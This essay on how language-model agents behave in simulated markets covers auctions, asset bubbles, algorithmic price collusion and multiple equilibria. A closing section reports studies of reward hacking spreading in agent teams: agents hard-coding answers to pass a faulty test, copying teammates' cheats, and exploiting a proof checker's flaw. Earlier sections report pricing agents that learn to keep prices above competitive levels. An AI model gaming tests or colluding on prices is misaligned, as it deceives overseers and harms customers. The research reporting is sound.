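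The last set of rules pairs traders at random, so average efficiency would be only 84 per cent even if every pair that could gain from trading did so. Gemini therefore did almost as well as possible in two of these markets, but it had the worst result of any model in the double auction, so a researcher who had seen only one market would have badly misjudged it.

In the double auction, GPT-5 also did better than GPT-5 mini, which realized 80 per cent of the gains. Struski and colleagues found the opposite for the next generation of models. The results may differ because Chupilkin's agents had one turn each, so they could not move their prices closer together a cent at a time. LiCalzi and colleagues' random traders realized only 50 per cent of the gains when each posted a single price, so language models may be more useful when a trader gets only one chance.

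The models also gave away most of the gains when they posted the prices. Buyers received 84 per cent when sellers posted them, but only 14 per cent when buyers did.

What agents know can matter as much as the rules. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten mostly newer models in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. In one condition, agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs.

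| Model | Efficiency when agents knew the rankings | Efficiency when agents knew exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

The extra information led agents to demand more. Suppose a buyer values a lamp at $10 and a seller can make it for $2. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid $7 and the seller might ask $5, and they trade. If each knows both figures, the buyer might bid $3 and the seller might ask $9, so they don't trade and both get nothing.

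Gemini 3.1 Pro realized 97 per cent of the possible gains in one auction but less than 60 per cent in a round of another. The effect of information also differs between models. When pairs of agents bargained over two goods, exact information reduced GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 98 to 91 per cent but raised GPT-6 Luna's from 69 to 79.

### Pricing an asset

These agents knew what the good was worth to them, but stock traders have to estimate what a share is worth, and people often do this badly.

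In experimental markets, early language models kept prices closer to an asset's value than people did. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), agents traded an asset that paid 0.4 or 1 per period with equal probability, while cash earned 5 per cent interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back each unit for 14. The average payment of 0.7 is 5 per cent of 14, so the asset was worth 14 throughout. In markets of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the price typically stayed within 1 of this value. With GPT-3.5, it was typically off by about 5. In human markets, the average price was off by about 21.

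These results support Parkes and Wellman, but Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found much more variety among 15 mostly later models. Their market gives traders a stronger reason to follow each other. In each of 50 periods, six agents forecast the next period's price, and a computer sets the current price at

(average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The asset pays a dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so the asset is worth 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone always forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so the forecasts are nearly right and the agents earn 93 per cent of the maximum reward. If one of the six agents forecasts 60 while the other five forecast 100, the price is about 92 and that agent earns nothing.

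GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60 when they traded with copies of themselves. Five other models formed bubbles (prices above 300 for at least three periods), as had five of six human groups. The remaining seven formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased, so the ideal model did not describe them well either.

More capable models were not steadily closer to the ideal. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from moderately capable models, which can extrapolate an accelerating trend but don't work out the asset's value. When the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in one such model, Qwen3-14B, bubbles stopped forming.

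Markets that mixed models were harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues ran the same market 50 times with six different models trading together. Only two of the six formed bubbles when they traded with copies of themselves. In the mixed market, bubbles formed in about half of the runs, sometimes after a long calm period.

They also placed one agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash both forecast 60 at first but then followed the trend, much as Hoare's Bank had done in 1720. In its written reasoning, Gemini tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned 536 per period out of a possible 1,300, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320. Bubbles also formed and burst faster with Gemini in the market. Gemini's advantage may have come partly from memory, because it could identify the 2008 experiment with people and sometimes cited the price formula, which nobody had given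 it.

An economist who had tested Gemini only with copies of itself would have expected it to steady this market. That prediction would have been wrong, even though Gemini was fairly good at pursuing its goal, because Gemini changed its strategy in a reasonable response to the other five agents.

### How a pricing program learns

Companies used programs to set prices long before language models existed. A simple learning program needs no theory of demand. It records what each price has earned on average, usually charges the price with the best average, and occasionally tries a random one. After the nth trial of a price, the new average is

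old average + (latest profit − old average) / n

If a shop has averaged $20 over nine trials of a price and earns $10 on the tenth, its estimate of what that price earns falls to $19.

This program ignores what its rival did. Q-learning, a slightly more complex method, can take that into account. Suppose two shops can each charge $10 or $12, and one shop's profit per round is as follows:

| | Rival charges $12 | Rival charges $10 |
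|---|---|---|
| Shop charges $12 | $30 | $8 |
| Shop charges $10 | $36 | $18 |

In a single round, $10 earns more whatever the rival does, so the competitive outcome is for both to charge $10. A Q-learning program works like this:

1. It looks at both shops' prices in the last round. There are four possible combinations, and it keeps a separate estimate of the value of each price for each combination.
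2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries the other.
3. It observes its profit and its rival's new price.
4. It moves its estimate part of the way towards the profit it just made plus the value of the position it is now in.

In symbols, the last step is

Q(s, p) ← (1 − a) Q(s, p) + a [profit + d × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here, s is the combination of prices in the last round, p is the price the program chose, and s′ is the combination that resulted. The last term uses the highest estimate among the prices p′ it could charge next. The learning rate a determines how far each result moves the estimate, and d determines how much the next round counts compared with this one.

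Suppose the rival charges $12 if both shops charged the same price last round, and $10 if they did not. If d is 0.9, a shop that always charges $12 earns $30 per round, worth $300. If it undercuts once, it earns $36 in that round, $18 in the next while both charge $10, and $30 per round after that, worth $295.20. A program whose initial estimate for undercutting is $310 will try it, but with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate falls to $308.52 after one trial and below $300 after 11. The program then has a reason to keep charging $12, although nobody programmed it to expect punishment for undercutting.

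Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that two Q-learning programs competing in a simulated market can learn by themselves to charge more than the competitive price. The programs kept prices up with strategies that resembled rewards and punishments. A price cut led to lower prices for several rounds, and the punishment gradually faded. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents (2026)* calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion, because nobody designed the programs to collude.

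Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets. The programs needed very long and costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them.

### Language models as price setters

Language models avoid the first problem because they need no further training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of LLM agents set prices in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that its competitor was a program.

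The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but profits under the first came close to what a monopolist selling both products would have earned. In an August 2026 update to the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

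The agents often mentioned the danger of a price war in their written reasoning. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. This shows that such reasoning can raise prices, but inserting the passage also resembles giving the agent a new instruction, so the test is weaker evidence about why agents charged high prices when nothing was inserted.

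A seller that keeps prices high may still be optimizing. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to maintain high prices, while others tended to undercut competitors and overestimated how profitable this would be. Language models that avoid price wars may resemble the more skilled managers.

LLM agents can also reduce competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market by specializing in different products.

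Companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as examples. They also cite research which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, although this does not show that AI pricing was the cause.

### Strategy or failed learning

A program can also set a high price because it has no record that a lower one would earn more. Suppose both shops use the simple averaging program and happen to experiment at the same time. When both charge $10, each records $18, and when both charge $12, each records $30. Both programs therefore rate $12 higher. Either shop could earn $36 by cutting its price alone, but if the programs rarely experiment, they may take a long time to detect this.

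Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2024) found that both explanations applied to simulated traders that used Q-learning. In some markets, the traders kept profits high by punishing aggressive trading, which the economists called "artificial intelligence". In others, the traders made the same errors in learning and all traded too cautiously, which the economists called "artificial stupidity".

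Pricing programs may keep prices high because they have learned to punish price cuts or because they have failed to learn to compete. Researchers can tell which by forcing one program to cut its price. A rival that has learned to punish will respond with a low price for a while, but one that has failed to learn has no such strategy. Customers pay the same high price either way, but better learning would bring prices down if the programs had failed to learn, and might keep them up if the programs had learned to punish.

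*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) gives an example of high prices that punishment cannot explain. Ten simulated households sold spare solar power to ten others, with the option of trading with the utility instead, which bought power at 10 cents per unit and sold it at 20. The averaging program needed about 40 rounds to learn to trade reliably and settled at 16.5 cents, above the 15 cents that Lotfi and colleagues treat as the equilibrium. The program keeps no record of its rivals' prices, so it cannot have learned to punish them.

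GPT-5 mini agents traded reliably from the first round, but their price rose from about 14 to 18 cents over 100 rounds and was still rising at the end. Lotfi and colleagues explain that sellers kept asking for slightly more, and buyers accepted because the utility would have charged them 20 cents. But 18 cents may not have been too high. Sellers offered as much power as buyers wanted, so any price between 10 and 20 cents would have balanced the market.

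Struski and colleagues warn against treating high prices and repeated one-cent cuts as signs that LLM agents are colluding, as some researchers do. That inference assumes that agents who weren't colluding would reach the competitive price, and in the auction experiments such agents often didn't. Fish and colleagues have stronger evidence than high prices alone, because their agents also responded to a competitor's price cuts with low prices for several rounds.

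### When the ideal model allows many outcomes

Even if pricing agents were perfectly rational, an economist might not be able to predict what they would charge. In the example with two shops, both charging $12 and punishing any price cut is an equilibrium. Both charging $10 forever is also an equilibrium, because a shop that expects its rival to charge $10 only loses by charging more. With suitable punishments, the shops could also alternate between the two prices in equilibrium.

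Game theorists have proved a general version of this, known as the folk theorem. If the same players meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any average profits that give each player more than the lowest profit the others could force on it. In the example, both shops could be maximizing long-run profit with an average profit of $18, $30 or many amounts in between.

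The asset market has the same difficulty. If everyone in Saxena and colleagues' experiment expects the price in period t to be

60 + c × 1.05ᵗ

then everyone will be right, whatever positive number c is, until the price reaches the limit of 1,000 that the experimenters set on forecasts. An economist who assumes perfect forecasts therefore needs another reason to predict a price of 60.

Optimization alone does not determine which of these outcomes occurs. For Q-learning programs, the outcome may depend on the order in which they happened to try different prices. For language models, it can depend on a sentence in the instructions. Lucas had hoped that studying how people adapt would narrow down the possibilities. Researchers would likewise have to study how these systems learn and what their users tell them, because knowing that they maximize profit would not be enough.

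### Copying a teammate's cheat

Many AI agents now work in teams and build on each other's results, so one agent's behaviour can spread to others. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to write code specially for a test, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing a line that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

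When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system automatically marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

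Agents could copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed or because it shows them a method that works, and there is evidence for both. The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw one still cheated.

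Alchian compared imitation among firms to heredity, and Penrose objected that firms have nothing like genes to keep their behaviour stable. The shared record gives these teams some of that stability, because it preserves one agent's method for the next. Since every honest solution fails the faulty test, cheating also looks like the most successful strategy. Agents that copy what succeeded will therefore spread the cheat, just as firms that copied the highest earner spread an output level that lowered everyone's profits.

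This kind of inheritance is strong but mostly ends with the conversation, because the models' weights do not change. Some agents first saw a record containing an accepted cheat, then received a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. They cheated on the new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. If a company trained its next model on such records, the effect might last longer, but Vaid did not test this.

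Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours with no label showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where no one posted warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted agent started cheating to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. The planted agent had only six neighbours, so most of the cheating in that first round must have had another source. Seeing honest teammates fail may have contributed, since this alone led 14 per cent of agents to cheat in a separate experiment. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

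Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the system had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if it had already accepted it.

A cheat can affect a whole project even if few agents copy it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, Google DeepMind researchers asked 100 Gemini agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the agents had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. Nine per cent of the agents exploited the flaw readily, and another 5 per cent hesitated first. But 24 per cent refused and took steps such as reporting the cheating.

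Models also differ in how readily they copy cheats. Vaid found that an accepted cheat greatly increased cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The ranking may depend on the task, since an earlier study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single model and a planted cheat, and all involved programming problems. They show that testing an agent alone can greatly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team, but they don't show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work.
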